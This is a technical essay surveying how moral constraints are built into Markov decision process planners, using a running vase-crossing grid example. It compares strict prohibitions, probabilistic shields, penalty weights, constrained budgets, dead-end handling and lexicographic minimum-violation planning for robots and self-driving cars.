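The researchers offer simplified versions of several ethical theories in this format. The strict one is named after divine command theory, which holds that whether an action is moral depends on whether a divine entity commands or forbids it. In this version, the ethical context is a set F of forbidden states, and the moral principle requires that in every state the chosen action has zero probability of leading into F.

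To find the best moral policy, they use linear programming. The unknowns are occupancy measures μ(s, a), the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The total reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the usual constraints make the numbers consistent from one state to the next. The divine command framework adds one condition for every state s, action a and forbidden state f:

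P(f | s, a) μ(s, a) = 0

If an action has any chance of leading to f, the first factor is positive, so the second must be zero and the agent never takes the action. This has the same effect as deleting the action. It also rules out any state with no permitted action, because the agent must act in every state it reaches.

They call the loss in value from compliance the price of morality, defined as the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy without the moral principle and the value of the best policy with it. In the crossing example, these values at the start are 16 and 0, a difference of 16. The price of morality is 17, the difference at the middle cell of column 2, one step from the vases. (Svegliato and colleagues discount rewards, which would change these numbers.) Nashed and colleagues chose the maximum because an average could hide a severe effect on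 a few states. But the maximum may come from a state the agent never visits, as it does here, so the difference at the start is worth reporting as well.

A system is realisable if at least one policy satisfies its moral principle, and unrealisable otherwise. The crossing example is realisable because staying put breaks no rule. The linear program therefore returns staying put as the optimal moral policy and reports no conflict. This weakens the argument that a refusal informs the designer, because the designer sees a solved problem and a robot that doesn't move. The designer can expose the conflict by checking how much value is lost by following the moral principle, which at the start is the entire value of the task, or by also requiring the robot to reach the goal. Since p(start) = 0 on the walled grid, no policy satisfies both requirements, and the program correctly reports that there is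 no solution.

### The driving simulations and the user study

Svegliato and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car driving across a city. The roads have speed limits of 25, 45 or 75 miles per hour. On each road, pedestrian traffic is light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2, and the car then chooses to drive at the limit, or 10 miles per hour above or below it. The reward depends on how long the trip takes. The researchers tried two sets of forbidden states on three trips and expressed the price of morality as a percentage of the value of the unconstrained policy.

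| Forbidden states | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Driving above the limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Also driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |

With the longer list, the car still took the shortest route but drove at or below the limit, depending on the pedestrians. Another framework, in which the car copies examples of cautious driving, produced the same prices as the longer list. This makes sense because the examples show driving at the limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic, which is the fastest the list allows. When the examples also avoided highways and crowded places, the price on the second trip rose to 94.43%.

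These results show that a strict rule can be practical, but they do not test it where a violation is unavoidable. The car could always comply by slowing down, so no trip resembled the walled grid, where every way forward is forbidden.

In the user study, seven experts in planning and robotics, experienced with MDPs but not with ethics, programmed a car to follow rules by changing its reward function in one task and by defining an ethical context in the other. They did the tasks in random order. In both, the car was never to drive above the speed limit in heavy pedestrian traffic, and was to commit lesser violations, such as speeding in light traffic, at most once on average. All the policies from the ethical contexts met these requirements and were as fast as the rules allowed. Most of those from modified rewards either broke the rules or were needlessly slow. The ethical contexts also took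 less time to write, 24 minutes on average compared with 45 for the modified rewards.

Seven people is a small sample, and the experts used a framework based on prima facie duties rather than the divine command framework. The prima facie framework allows a limited total penalty for neglected duties. (*Putting a price on forbidden states* covers budgets of this kind.) An earlier demonstration by the same researchers, *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), also used the prima facie framework, for a robot that has to keep quiet and keep its distance from people in a library. The study is therefore some evidence for specifying rules separately from rewards, but not for making those rules absolute.

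### Attaching values to transitions

*Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) puts moral information on transitions instead of states. The designer marks each moral value as positive, negative or neutral, and each transition promotes a value, demotes it or does neither. Promoting a negative value causes harm, and demoting it repairs harm. The agent first minimises harm, then maximises good among the policies that tie.

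Repairs count for slightly less than the harm they undo, so an agent can't bring its harm score back to zero by breaking things and mending them. The score is harm caused − harm repaired + ε × harm repaired, with ε between 0 and 1. In an example from Stojanovski and colleagues, one policy causes 1 unit of harm, a second causes 2 and repairs 1, and a third causes 2 and repairs none. With ε = 0.1, their scores are 1, 1.1 and 2. The first policy is preferred because its score is lowest, although the third does the most good.

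In the crossing example, staying put causes no harm and again comes out best. An ethical MDP differs from a strict prohibition only when every policy causes harm. It then returns the least harmful policy, whereas the divine command framework returns none. However, each transition can promote a value by only one unit, so if the designer lists a single negative value, destruction, entering the three-vase cell counts the same as entering the one-vase cell. To get the counts right, the designer has to list each vase as a separate value, which is manageable for four vases but would be tedious for a whole house.

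### When every action carries some risk

On the slippery grid without the wall, a strict rule removes the one risky move on the bottom route, so the agent stays put even though the probability of breaking anything is only 0.1. It would do the same if the probability were one in a billion. If every action, including staying put, had some tiny chance of breaking a vase, no policy would satisfy the rule. A delivery robot on a real street is arguably in this position. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of classical shields, which may block most actions because each has some remote chance of a bad outcome.

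One way to relax the rule is to compare each action with the safest one available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) does this with a parameter δ, unrelated to Moldovan and Abbeel's δ. At δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. It never blocks the safest action, so the agent always has something to do. On the slippery grid, however, staying put has zero risk. Because the shield compares risks by their ratio, any δ above 0 still blocks every action with positive risk, making the shield as strict as the original rule. Where every action is risky, comparing actions one at a time puts no limit on the total risk, as Heck and colleagues point out.

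Another way is to set an absolute limit on risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on a slippery grid with lava, using risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and the threshold determines how far from the lava the shield keeps them. Such a limit is harder to enforce than a prohibition, because no shield can always keep the risk within the limit and also leave every acceptable policy alone. Heck and colleagues prove this with a small example. Suppose that chance sends the agent into one of two rooms with equal probability, that each room has a harmless action and a disastrous one, and that the designer accepts a 0.5 probability of disaster. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one of the rooms is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both is not. The shield can observe only the room the agent is in. If it allows the disastrous action in both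 rooms, it lets through a policy that is certain to end in disaster. If it blocks that action in either room, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

An advantage of the strict rule is that when the tolerated risk is zero, checking each action separately is enough, with no need for history or guesses about other situations. But this requires knowing which outcomes are possible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this with a method that learns a model covering a range of environments and blocks any policy that would be unsafe in at least one of them.

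Like p(start), a strict rule treats breaking one vase the same as breaking three. If a power cut disabled the shield, or the owner overrode it because the parcel was urgent, the agent would have no reason under the rule to go along the top.

### Revising the goal or the rules

Svegliato and colleagues reply to these objections that if the agent can't complete the task within the rules, the developer should reconsider the moral implications of the system and then, if it is safe, change the model or the ethical context. In the crossing example, the developer could take the top cell off the forbidden list. The best permitted policy would then be the top crossing, worth 14, and the value lost by obeying the rules, measured from the start, would fall from 16 to 2. The agent would break one vase and still be unable to touch the other three. Moving the top vase before lifting the ban, or opening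 the wall, would give the same 14 without breaking anything. The owner could also decide that the errand isn't worth a vase and cancel it.

The strict rule thus leaves a person to compare one vase with three. I think this is the best answer to the complaint that the rule can't make that comparison, but it assumes that the person can see where the conflict lies. When the list of rules is long, a report that says only that no policy exists is not much help. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) generate short explanations automatically in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*. In their example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the system chooses a whole number y. One rule says that if x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. The other says that if x is at least 2, y must be below x. Each looks harmless, but if the environment plays 1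 and then 2, the system needs a whole number above 1 and below 2. The explanation is that pair of moves, which a designer can understand without studying the environment's full strategy.

Revising the rules is practical when the conflict is discovered before deployment, someone with the authority to change them is available, and the agent can wait safely in the meantime. A household robot that does the same few errands in a known building may well meet these conditions. They are much harder to meet when the agent is still learning its environment, because the conflict may first appear while the agent is moving, and a person would have to resolve it within seconds. In some situations, staying put is also harmful (see *What the harm is measured against*).

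A designer can also respond to a refusal by loosening the rule until the program returns a policy. Nashed and colleagues simulated cars merging from two lanes into one, under a moral principle based on the Golden Rule that limits how much worse off the agent may make any other driver. In a version with an added risk of accidents, no policy satisfied the principle at tolerances below 0.5. At 0.5 and above, the car never let another car in, just as it would have done with no moral principle. A designer who raised the tolerance just enough to get a policy would therefore have removed the rule's effect entirely.

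## Putting a price on forbidden states

A finite penalty for each violation lets an agent act when harm is unavoidable, but still gives it a reason to do less harm. Under the strict rule, the agent in the crossing example stays put. If it instead loses 5 points per broken vase, it takes the top crossing, which is worth 14 − 5 = 9, over the middle crossing, which is worth 16 − 15 = 1.

A penalty also works better than the strict rule when risks are small. If a route has a one in a billion chance of breaking a vase, the strict rule forbids it. With a penalty, the agent subtracts a billionth of the penalty from the route's expected reward, which will hardly ever change its choice. But someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and the agent's behaviour changes abruptly at certain values.

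### Three ranges of the penalty weight

Let w be the penalty weight, the number of points the agent loses per broken vase. The middle crossing is then worth 16 − 3w, the top crossing 14 − w, and staying put 0.

| Penalty weight | Middle crossing | Top crossing | Staying put | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 0 | Middle crossing |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 0 | Either crossing |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | Top crossing |
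| 14 | −26 | 0 | 0 | Top crossing or staying put |
| 20 | −44 | −6 | 0 | Staying put |

The first threshold is w = 1. The top crossing takes two more steps and saves two vases, so it is better once the penalty for breaking a vase exceeds the penalty for a step. The second threshold is w = 14, where the penalty for one vase equals the value of the whole errand by the careful route. The agent behaves the same for every w between the thresholds, whether w is 2 or 13.

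A designer who does not know the thresholds can set w below or above this range. If they consider vases a minor matter, they might try w = 0.5, watch the agent break three, and decide that penalties don't work. A designer who takes breakage seriously might try w = 100, watch the agent refuse, and decide that the errand can't be done without breaking too much. Even a designer who tries both values may conclude that the agent must either break three vases or stay at home, because it doesn't use the top crossing in either run.

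The thresholds can't be worked out from the value of a vase alone, because they depend on other parts of the model. The lower one depends on the length of the detour, and the upper one depends on the reward for reaching the goal. Raising that reward from 20 to 100 moves the upper threshold from 14 to 94. The thresholds also depend on the agent's position. The careful route is worth 15 from the middle cell of column 2, so with w = 14.5 an agent there sets out, while an agent at the start stays put.

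The middle range can disappear. With a reward of 7 for arriving, both crossings are worth 0 at w = 1, and the range shrinks to that single point. With a reward of 6.5, the top crossing is worth 0.5 − w and the middle crossing 2.5 − 3w. The top crossing beats staying put only when w is below 0.5, and at those weights the middle crossing is worth more, so no penalty weight makes the careful route the best choice.

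### Capping violations

It may be easier to say how many vases the agent may break than to say what a vase is worth. A constrained MDP takes that number directly. It has a second function besides the reward, which assigns a cost to each action in each state, and it limits the expected total cost. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as

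maximise V_r^π(s₁) subject to V_c^π(s₁) ≤ b

where V_r^π(s₁) is the expected total reward of policy π from the start, V_c^π(s₁) is its expected total cost, and b is the budget. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, give each kind of cost its own limit. In a house with vases and a cat, the designer could set one budget for each and would never have to state how many vases a cat is worth.

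In the crossing example, let the cost be the number of broken vases and the budget d. The best value is then

- 14d for d between 0 and 1;
- 14 + (d − 1) for d between 1 and 3;
- 16 for any larger budget.

The agent reaches these values by mixing its three courses. With a budget d below 1, it takes the top crossing with probability d and otherwise stays put. With a budget between 1 and 3, it always crosses, going through the middle with probability (d − 1)/2 and taking the top crossing otherwise.

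The best value rises at a rate of 14 per vase and then at a rate of 1 per vase. These are the thresholds from the table, and the method of Lagrange multipliers explains why. It replaces the limit with a charge of λ per vase and credits the agent with λd for its allowance:

L(π, λ) = V_r^π(s₁) − λ (V_c^π(s₁) − d)

The number λ, which may not be negative, is the multiplier. For a fixed λ the credit is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L is simply the best policy in an ordinary MDP with penalty weight λ. Let g(λ) be that maximum. A policy that keeps within the budget has a bracket of zero or less, so L is at least as large as its reward. Therefore g(λ) is never below the best value within the budget, and the lowest point of g gives the tightest bound. Buckley and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that this bound is exact. With a budget of half a vase,

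- g(λ) = 16 − 2.5λ for λ up to 1;
- g(λ) = 14 − 0.5λ for λ between 1 and 14;
- g(λ) = 0.5λ for λ above 14.

The function falls to its minimum of 7 (14 × ½) at λ = 14 and then rises. With a budget of two vases, g has its minimum of 15 at λ = 1. With a budget of one vase, g equals 14 for every λ from 1 to 14, which is the whole range of penalty weights that lead to the top crossing.

So a budget still implies an exchange rate between vases and steps. A designer who caps breakage at half a vase has in effect set the penalty for breaking a vase at 14, perhaps without realising it. Looking at the multiplier afterwards is a good way to check the budget. If 14 seems far too high, the budget is too tight.

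The price alone doesn't determine the policy, though. At w = 14 the agent is indifferent between the top crossing and staying put, and only the budget determines how often it should cross. Buckley and colleagues handle this by averaging. Their algorithm repeatedly solves an ordinary MDP at the current prices, then raises the price of any cost that exceeded its limit and lowers the others. At the end it picks a policy at random from all the rounds.

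A simplified version on the crossing example, with a budget of half a vase, starts at a price of 0 and changes the price each round by the number of vases over or under the budget. The agent first takes the middle crossing, which lifts the price to 2.5. It then takes the top crossing for 23 rounds, until the price reaches 14, and after that it alternates between crossing and staying put. A policy drawn from 1,000 rounds breaks about 0.514 vases on average, slightly over the budget, and more rounds shrink the excess. (*Whether the methods work beyond small grids* takes up prices that change while the agent is still learning.)

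### Randomising over harm

With a budget of half a vase, the agent tosses a coin, takes the top crossing on heads and stays put on tails. Each run breaks either one vase or none, so the agent meets the budget only on average. People disagree about whether a designer should accept such a policy.

The argument for letting the agent flip a coin is that it runs many errands. Over a hundred errands in a hundred similar rooms, it delivers about fifty parcels and breaks about fifty vases, which is as many as the budget allows. If it could use only deterministic policies, it would have to stay at home every time, because every crossing exceeds the limit, so flipping the coin earns it an average of 7 more points per errand.

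The coin is harder to defend on a single errand, because the toss has no bearing on whether delivering the parcel justifies breaking the vase. The agent should go if it does and stay if it doesn't, however the coin lands. An agent that follows the coin and breaks the vase can give the owner no better reason than the toss.

A limit on average harm can also permit more harm in one run than the designer intended. In the version with a reward of 6.5 for arriving and a budget of one vase, a designer would probably expect the agent to take the top crossing, which breaks exactly one vase and is worth 0.5. But an agent can also break one vase on average by taking the middle crossing, which breaks three, one time in three and otherwise staying put. This earns an average of 2.5/3, or about 0.83. The optimal policy under this limit therefore breaks either three vases or none in each run.

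For people who want to avoid risk, *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2014) recommends requiring the agent to reach its target within a given length with high enough probability (a percentile criterion) instead of minimizing the expected length. The designer can likewise require the agent to break at most one vase with probability 1, which rules out the middle crossing in every run and makes the top crossing the best choice, even with the smaller reward. Since the state records which vases are broken, the planner only has to delete the states in which the middle three are broken. But a percentile limit does not always stop the agent from randomizing. If the designer instead allows a 0.5 probability of breaking anything, the agent on the original grid again crosses half the time.

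### Budgets that no policy can meet

As long as the agent may stay put, it can meet any budget. If it must reach the goal with certainty, it breaks at least one vase in every run, and every budget below 1 is infeasible. More generally, an agent that must arrive with probability q breaks at least q vases on average, so it needs a budget of at least q. On the slippery grid without the wall, certain arrival needs a budget of only 0.3 vases, because the bottom route carries a 0.1 chance of slipping into the three. (After such a slip the agent can step back down and finish without touching the top vase.)

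A multiplier that grows without limit is a sign that no policy can meet the budget. Suppose the agent must reach the goal and the budget is half a vase. For λ above 1, the best policy is the top crossing and g(λ) = 14 − 0.5λ, which falls without limit as λ grows. An algorithm that raises λ each time the agent exceeds the budget will therefore raise it forever, while the agent keeps taking the top crossing. No value of λ can make the agent do better, though a designer who sees this might think λ is still too low.

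A budget only slightly above the minimum causes trouble for an agent that has to learn its environment. Liu and colleagues measure this margin by the Slater constant, which is the budget minus the lowest expected cost of any policy. In the crossing example, the constant is d − 1 when arrival is compulsory. Their bound on the number of learning episodes does not depend on the constant if the learned policy may exceed its budget slightly, but it grows with the constant's inverse square if the policy must stay strictly within budget. In the strict case, the bound for a budget of 1.1 vases is about a hundred times the bound for a budget of 2, and it is infinite for a budget of exactly 1, which a designer who wants no more harm than necessary would choose.

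### Infinite penalties

A designer can use an infinite penalty to express an absolute prohibition only if some policy carries no risk of violating it. In the crossing example, the penalty works while the agent may stay put, because both crossings are worth minus infinity and staying put is worth 0. When every policy risks a violation, every policy has an infinite expected loss, because any positive probability multiplied by an infinite penalty is infinite. A policy with a one in a million chance of breaking a vase then has the same value as a policy certain to break three. If arrival is compulsory, the agent therefore has no reason to prefer the top crossing.

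In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) set out what to do in this situation. They start from the stochastic shortest path problem, in which an agent minimises its expected cost of reaching a goal. The standard theory excludes dead ends by assuming that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state. They drop this assumption in three stages.

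In the mildest case, dead ends exist, but the agent can avoid them all from a known starting state. Value iteration over the whole state space doesn't converge, because dead ends have infinite cost. A search from the starting state still works. Its cost estimates grow without limit for dead ends and converge for the other states, so the search rules out routes into dead ends.

The other two classes cover dead ends that the agent may hit no matter what it does, and they differ in whether the penalty D for hitting one is finite or infinite. For the finite case, Kolobov and colleagues describe someone who remembers, on the day of a concert in another city, that they have a ticket. A private jet would almost certainly get them there on time. A regular flight with a connection is much cheaper but may arrive too late. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the regular flight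 is the rational choice.

Simply charging D at each dead end has an odd consequence. Suppose the only action in some state costs ε(D + 1), and leads to the goal with probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε. This state is more expensive than a dead end, although the agent can still succeed from it, and a larger D doesn't help. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent pay D and give up in any state where going on would cost at least as much:

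J(s) = min { D, minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ] }

Here J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, and C(s, a) is the cost of action a in that state. The change is equivalent to adding an action that ends the task at a cost of D. The result is an ordinary shortest path problem, which standard algorithms can solve.

The crossing example fits this form if we count in costs. The middle crossing costs 4 + 3w and the top crossing costs 6 + w. An agent that stays put forgoes the 20 points for arriving, so setting the cost of giving up to D = 20 leads to the same choices as before. Raising w, the penalty for harm, makes the agent more willing to give up, while raising D, the penalty for failure, makes it more willing to break vases.

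### Ranking success before cost

For an infinite D, Kolobov and colleagues use two criteria in order. The agent first maximises its probability of reaching the goal. Among the policies that tie, it minimises the expected cost, averaged only over the runs that reach the goal. (*Reaching the goal with the least violation* covers orderings that apply to rules instead of to success and cost.) In the crossing example, both crossings are certain to reach the goal and staying put never does, so the agent crosses, taking the top route whenever w is above 1. An infinite penalty on failure therefore makes the agent cross at any finite penalty per vase, whereas an infinite penalty on vases makes it stay put.

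Their example is an ascent of Mount Everest, where every route carries some risk of death and climbers may regard the price of their lives as infinite. They treat maximising the chance of reaching the summit as equivalent to minimising the chance of a fatal accident, which is true only if every failure to reach the summit is a fatal accident. The criterion suits people who have already decided to climb, but it ranks staying at home last, although that is the safest choice, because a climber who stays at home has no chance of reaching the summit.

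The algorithm for this class works in two stages. The first computes P*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state s. The second removes the dead ends and every action that falls short of P*, replaces each remaining transition probability by

P(s′ | s, a) P*(s′) / P*(s)

and minimises the expected cost in the new model. The new probabilities are those that hold given that the agent eventually succeeds. Take the slippery grid without the wall, and suppose that vase cells disable the agent and that waiting costs 1, like any move. (If waiting were free, the second stage would choose to wait forever.) In the bottom cell of column 3, a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.9. P* is 0.9 in that cell and 1 in the next, so the new probability is 0.9 × 1 / 0.9 = 1. The successful runs take about 6.5 moves on average, compared with 6 if the agent never slipped.

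Kolobov and colleagues also prove that a large enough finite penalty gives the same optimal policies as an infinite one. In the crossing example with w = 20, the top crossing costs 26, so any D above 26 makes the agent cross. If the penalty is too small, the agent can be much less likely to succeed than it could be. In their example, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 and is equally likely to reach the goal or a dead end. With a penalty of D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so an agent that minimises expected cost may choose either, although the first is twice as likely to succeed.

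They know of no principled way to find the threshold in advance, but a guess of D = 500 gave a policy that was optimal under both criteria on all 21 of their test problems, which came from planning competitions and mostly had unavoidable dead ends. Solving the finite version was at least ten times as fast as the two-stage method. The two-stage method was slowest when the goal was reachable with certainty, because it had to prove this, whereas a standard shortest path algorithm assumes it.

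Raising the penalty D to 500 million changed the finite version's solving time by a factor of 1.5 at most. A search that starts with a cost of 0 for a dead end and adds 1 at each update needs D updates to finish, but the program recognised most dead ends immediately and set their cost to D. Switching this recognition off increased the solving time by orders of magnitude.

These results support choosing a very large D when success comes before everything else, because any value above the threshold leads to the same policies. They do not support choosing a very large w, because the penalty on vases also has an upper threshold, above which the agent gives up. A very large w is harmless only if the agent cannot give up.

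### Counting the failed runs

Teichteil-Königsbuch (2012), in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, independently proposed the same ranking, success first and then the average cost of the successful runs. In his example, two policies reach the goal with probability 0.95 and a third with probability 0.05. The third policy's first action has a cost of −1, and it usually leads to a dead end that costs nothing. The expected costs over all runs are 1.1, 2.1 and −0.9, so an agent that minimises expected cost takes the third policy and nearly always fails. If each step in the dead end cost 1, all three expected costs would be infinite. Discounting would make them finite, but the costs of failed runs could still lead the agent to choose a policy that is less likely to succeed.

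Leaving out the failed runs is a serious defect when the costs are harms. Suppose two policies both reach the goal with probability 0.9. The first breaks no vases when it succeeds but twenty when it fails. The second breaks one vase when it succeeds and none when it fails. Averaged over successful runs, the first policy breaks no vases and the second breaks one, so the agent chooses the first. Over all runs, though, the first breaks an average of 2 vases and the second 0.9.

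Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, proposed a criterion that handles this case correctly. The agent still maximises its probability of success first, but then minimises the expected cost over all runs. In Otsubo's formulation, costs stop accumulating once the agent can no longer reach the goal. This keeps the total finite, but a robot stuck behind a locked door could keep knocking over vases without affecting its score.

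All these rankings put a small gain in the probability of success above any saving in cost. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (Freire, Delgado and Reis, 2019) uses a criterion that limits this priority. Each run receives a utility that decreases with its cost, plus a bonus K for reaching the goal. If the cost-based utility lies between 0 and 1 and K is greater than 1, every successful run is better than every failed one, but the agent may still accept a lower probability of success for lower costs. With K = 9, it can prefer a less reliable policy only if that policy is more than 90% as likely to succeed as the alternative.

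Under this criterion, the best action can depend on the cost the agent has already accumulated, so the planner may need a lot of memory to store the policy. Freire and colleagues keep the policy finite by making the utility fall exponentially with cost. Once the accumulated cost is high enough, further costs hardly change the utility, and the agent maximises its probability of success. This may be reasonable when the cost is fuel, but when it is broken vases, each one the agent breaks lowers the utility by less than the one before.

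Otsubo caps the probability of failure instead of using a finite penalty D, partly because the designer can't tell from D how often the resulting policy will fail. He solves the capped problem as a game in which an opponent divides weight between the agent's cost and its failure probability, and the agent minimises the worst-case weighted total. The weights act as a Lagrange multiplier, and the solution is again a random choice among deterministic policies. He makes the calculation tractable by replacing the failure probability with an approximation that never underestimates it, so any policy that meets the cap under the approximation also meets the true cap.

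Every penalty, budget and failure limit above relies on the probabilities in the model. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's breaking point as the smallest number of disturbances outside the model that would push the policy below its required probability of success. In the paper's example, a drone can fly close to some trees or keep its distance. Both paths reach the target in still air, but a single gust can wreck the drone on the path near the trees. The bottom route on the grid without the wall or the slips has the same weakness. In the model, the agent is certain to break nothing, so it incurs no penalty at any w and meets a budget of 0, but one push upwards in column 3 would put it among the three vases.

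## Reaching the goal with the least violation

Penalties and budgets both imply an exchange rate between harm and the task, and some exchange rates are hard to defend. Saisubramanian and colleagues, for example, point out that the time a robot takes to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug have different units. A designer who cannot defend a rate may prefer to rank the objectives. The agent does as well as it can on the first objective, uses the second only to choose among plans that tie on the first, and so on. This is called lexicographic ordering because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

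Traffic rules can conflict in a way that calls for such a ranking. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describe two rules from Singapore's driving handbooks. One requires drivers to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and the other forbids them to cross a solid double white line. If a car is badly parked in a lane with such a line, a self-driving car may have to break one of the rules to pass. It could obey both by waiting behind the parked car, but it would make no progress while it waited.

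### The order decides

In the crossing example, we can score each plan by whether it misses the goal, how many vases it breaks and how many steps it takes. Lower is better on all three. The middle crossing scores (0, 3, 4), the top crossing (0, 1, 6) and staying put (1, 0, 0).

| First | Second | Third | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Vases | Steps | Top crossing |
| Goal | Steps | Vases | Middle crossing |
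| Vases | Goal or steps | The other | Staying put |
| Steps | Goal or vases | The other | Staying put |

Only one of the six possible rankings leads to the top crossing. The designer no longer has to say how many steps a vase is worth, but choosing a ranking still means answering the example's two moral questions: whether the errand matters more than the vases, and whether the vases matter more than speed.

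Ranking the objectives has an advantage over penalizing violations, because the result doesn't depend on the reward for reaching the goal. When that reward was only 6.5, no penalty weight made the top crossing the best choice. An agent that ranks the goal first, then vases, then steps takes the top crossing at any reward.

### From rules to a search

Minimum-violation planning applies this idea to robots that must follow many rules. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) give each task or rule a reward and look for the plan with the largest total reward.

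1. Describe the world as a transition system, a graph of states in which every move has a certain result. Each state has labels for what is true there, such as "at the goal" or "top vase broken".
2. Write each task and rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as F ("eventually") and G ("always") to ordinary logic. The errand is then F(at the goal), and the rule that protects the top vase is G(not top vase broken).
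3. Translate each formula into a Büchi automaton, a small machine that reads the labels of the visited states one by one. It accepts an endless sequence of labels if it can pass through its accepting states infinitely often. The automaton for the errand needs two states. It waits in the first until it reads "at the goal", then moves to the second, which is accepting, and remains there.
4. Combine the automata into one weighted automaton with a layer for each formula. A run earns a formula's reward on entering its layer and can leave only by satisfying that automaton's acceptance conditions. Runs may skip layers, so the combined automaton accepts plans that break rules, but they earn less.
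5. Pair every state of the world with every state of the combined automaton. A path through these pairs, called the product, is a plan together with its score. The program searches for a path that leads to a loop the robot can repeat forever, choosing the loop with the largest reward. In the crossing example, the loop could be staying at the goal.

Trying every subset of n formulas separately could take 2ⁿ searches, but this method needs only one. The product's size may still grow exponentially with the length of the formulas.

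The designer ranks the formulas strictly by giving the i-th of n formulas a reward of 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ. With three formulas, the rewards are 4, 2 and 1, so satisfying the first earns more reward than satisfying both of the others.

Each formula is either satisfied or not, so a single formula can't measure how much harm a plan does. If one rule forbids breaking any vase, both crossings violate it and tie. The designer could write one rule per vase, but ranking those rules can make things worse. Suppose the errand is worth 16, the top vase 8, and the three middle vases 4, 2 and 1. The top crossing earns 16 + 7 = 23 and the middle crossing 16 + 8 = 24, so the agent breaks three vases to save the one that happened to be listed first. If each vase is worth 1 instead, the top crossing earns 19 and the middle crossing 17, so it breaks only one. Harms of the same kind should therefore be added up, even if the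 designer ranks different kinds.

In the case study by Tůmová and colleagues, two drones and a ground vehicle have to rescue three captured units from enemy territory. Each rescue is worth 10 points, and each vehicle that survives and returns to base is worth 1. Not everyone can be saved, and the best plan rescues two units and sacrifices one drone. The three vehicles together are worth less than one rescue, so rescues effectively rank above vehicles. With a fleet of more than ten vehicles, the same rewards would no longer guarantee that ranking.

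### Measuring how badly a rule is broken

Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, replace the yes-or-no test with a level of unsafety. For each rule, this is the least amount of time one would have to cut out of the trip for the remainder to obey the rule, multiplied by the rule's weight. A car that spends five seconds in the wrong lane, under a rule with weight 1, has a level of 5. (For some rules, such as those on crossing a line, they charge a fixed amount per crossing.)

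To compute this, they add transitions to each rule's automaton that let it move from any state to any other on any label. The original transitions have weight zero, and each new one has the rule's weight. The automaton now accepts every trip, and the smallest total weight of an accepting run is the trip's level of unsafety for that rule. The planner adds up these levels within each priority class and compares the totals lexicographically. It puts reaching the goal first, then minimises the level of unsafety, then time. With all four vases in one class, it chooses the top crossing.

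Violations of rules in the same class are still weighed against each other. In the road simulations, the top class contains the rule against driving on the pavement, and the next contains the rule against crossing a solid centre line. The lowest class contains two rules, which give the car a penalty of 1 point per unit of time for driving in the wrong direction and 10 points for each crossing of a dotted line. In a test with two obstacles and no penalty for crossing the dotted line, the car returned to its own lane between the obstacles. When crossings were penalised, it stayed in the wrong lane until it had passed both, because this lowered its total penalty from 87.4 to 84.1.

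A real car can occupy infinitely many positions, so the planner samples positions at random, connects nearby ones with curves the car can drive, and keeps the best route found so far. As the number of samples grows, the route converges to the best one with probability 1, but an early answer can be much worse. In one simulation, the planner had found a route with unsafety levels of (0, 0, 28.3) after 60 seconds. After 120 seconds, it had found a much longer route with levels of (0, 0, 1.6). Travel time comes last in the ranking, so the planner will accept any amount of extra travel time to reduce violations.

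Reyes Castro and colleagues also tried the method on a self-driving golf cart on a university campus in Singapore, at about 10 kilometres an hour. When a stalled car blocked its lane, the cart moved into the oncoming lane, passed the car and returned. A bend in the road made the oncoming lane the shorter route, so the cart returned because of the rules. The test was a demonstration, with no count of successes and failures.

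The planner ranks reaching the goal above every rule on its list, so it would break them all if necessary rather than cancel the trip. Avoiding obstacles is not on the list but is a strict requirement, and the planner discards any curve that runs into one. Driving on the pavement is the most serious violation it allows.

### Twelve ranked rules

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, use a logic in which each formula gives a number for how well or badly a trajectory satisfies it. For a speed limit, the number could be the margin below the limit, which turns negative when the car goes too fast. An ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that obeys every rule. The minimum-violation planner takes over only if this fails and a repair step fails too. Because its trajectories break rules by design, Halder and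 colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve them, with a fail-safe manoeuvre ready in case of refusal.

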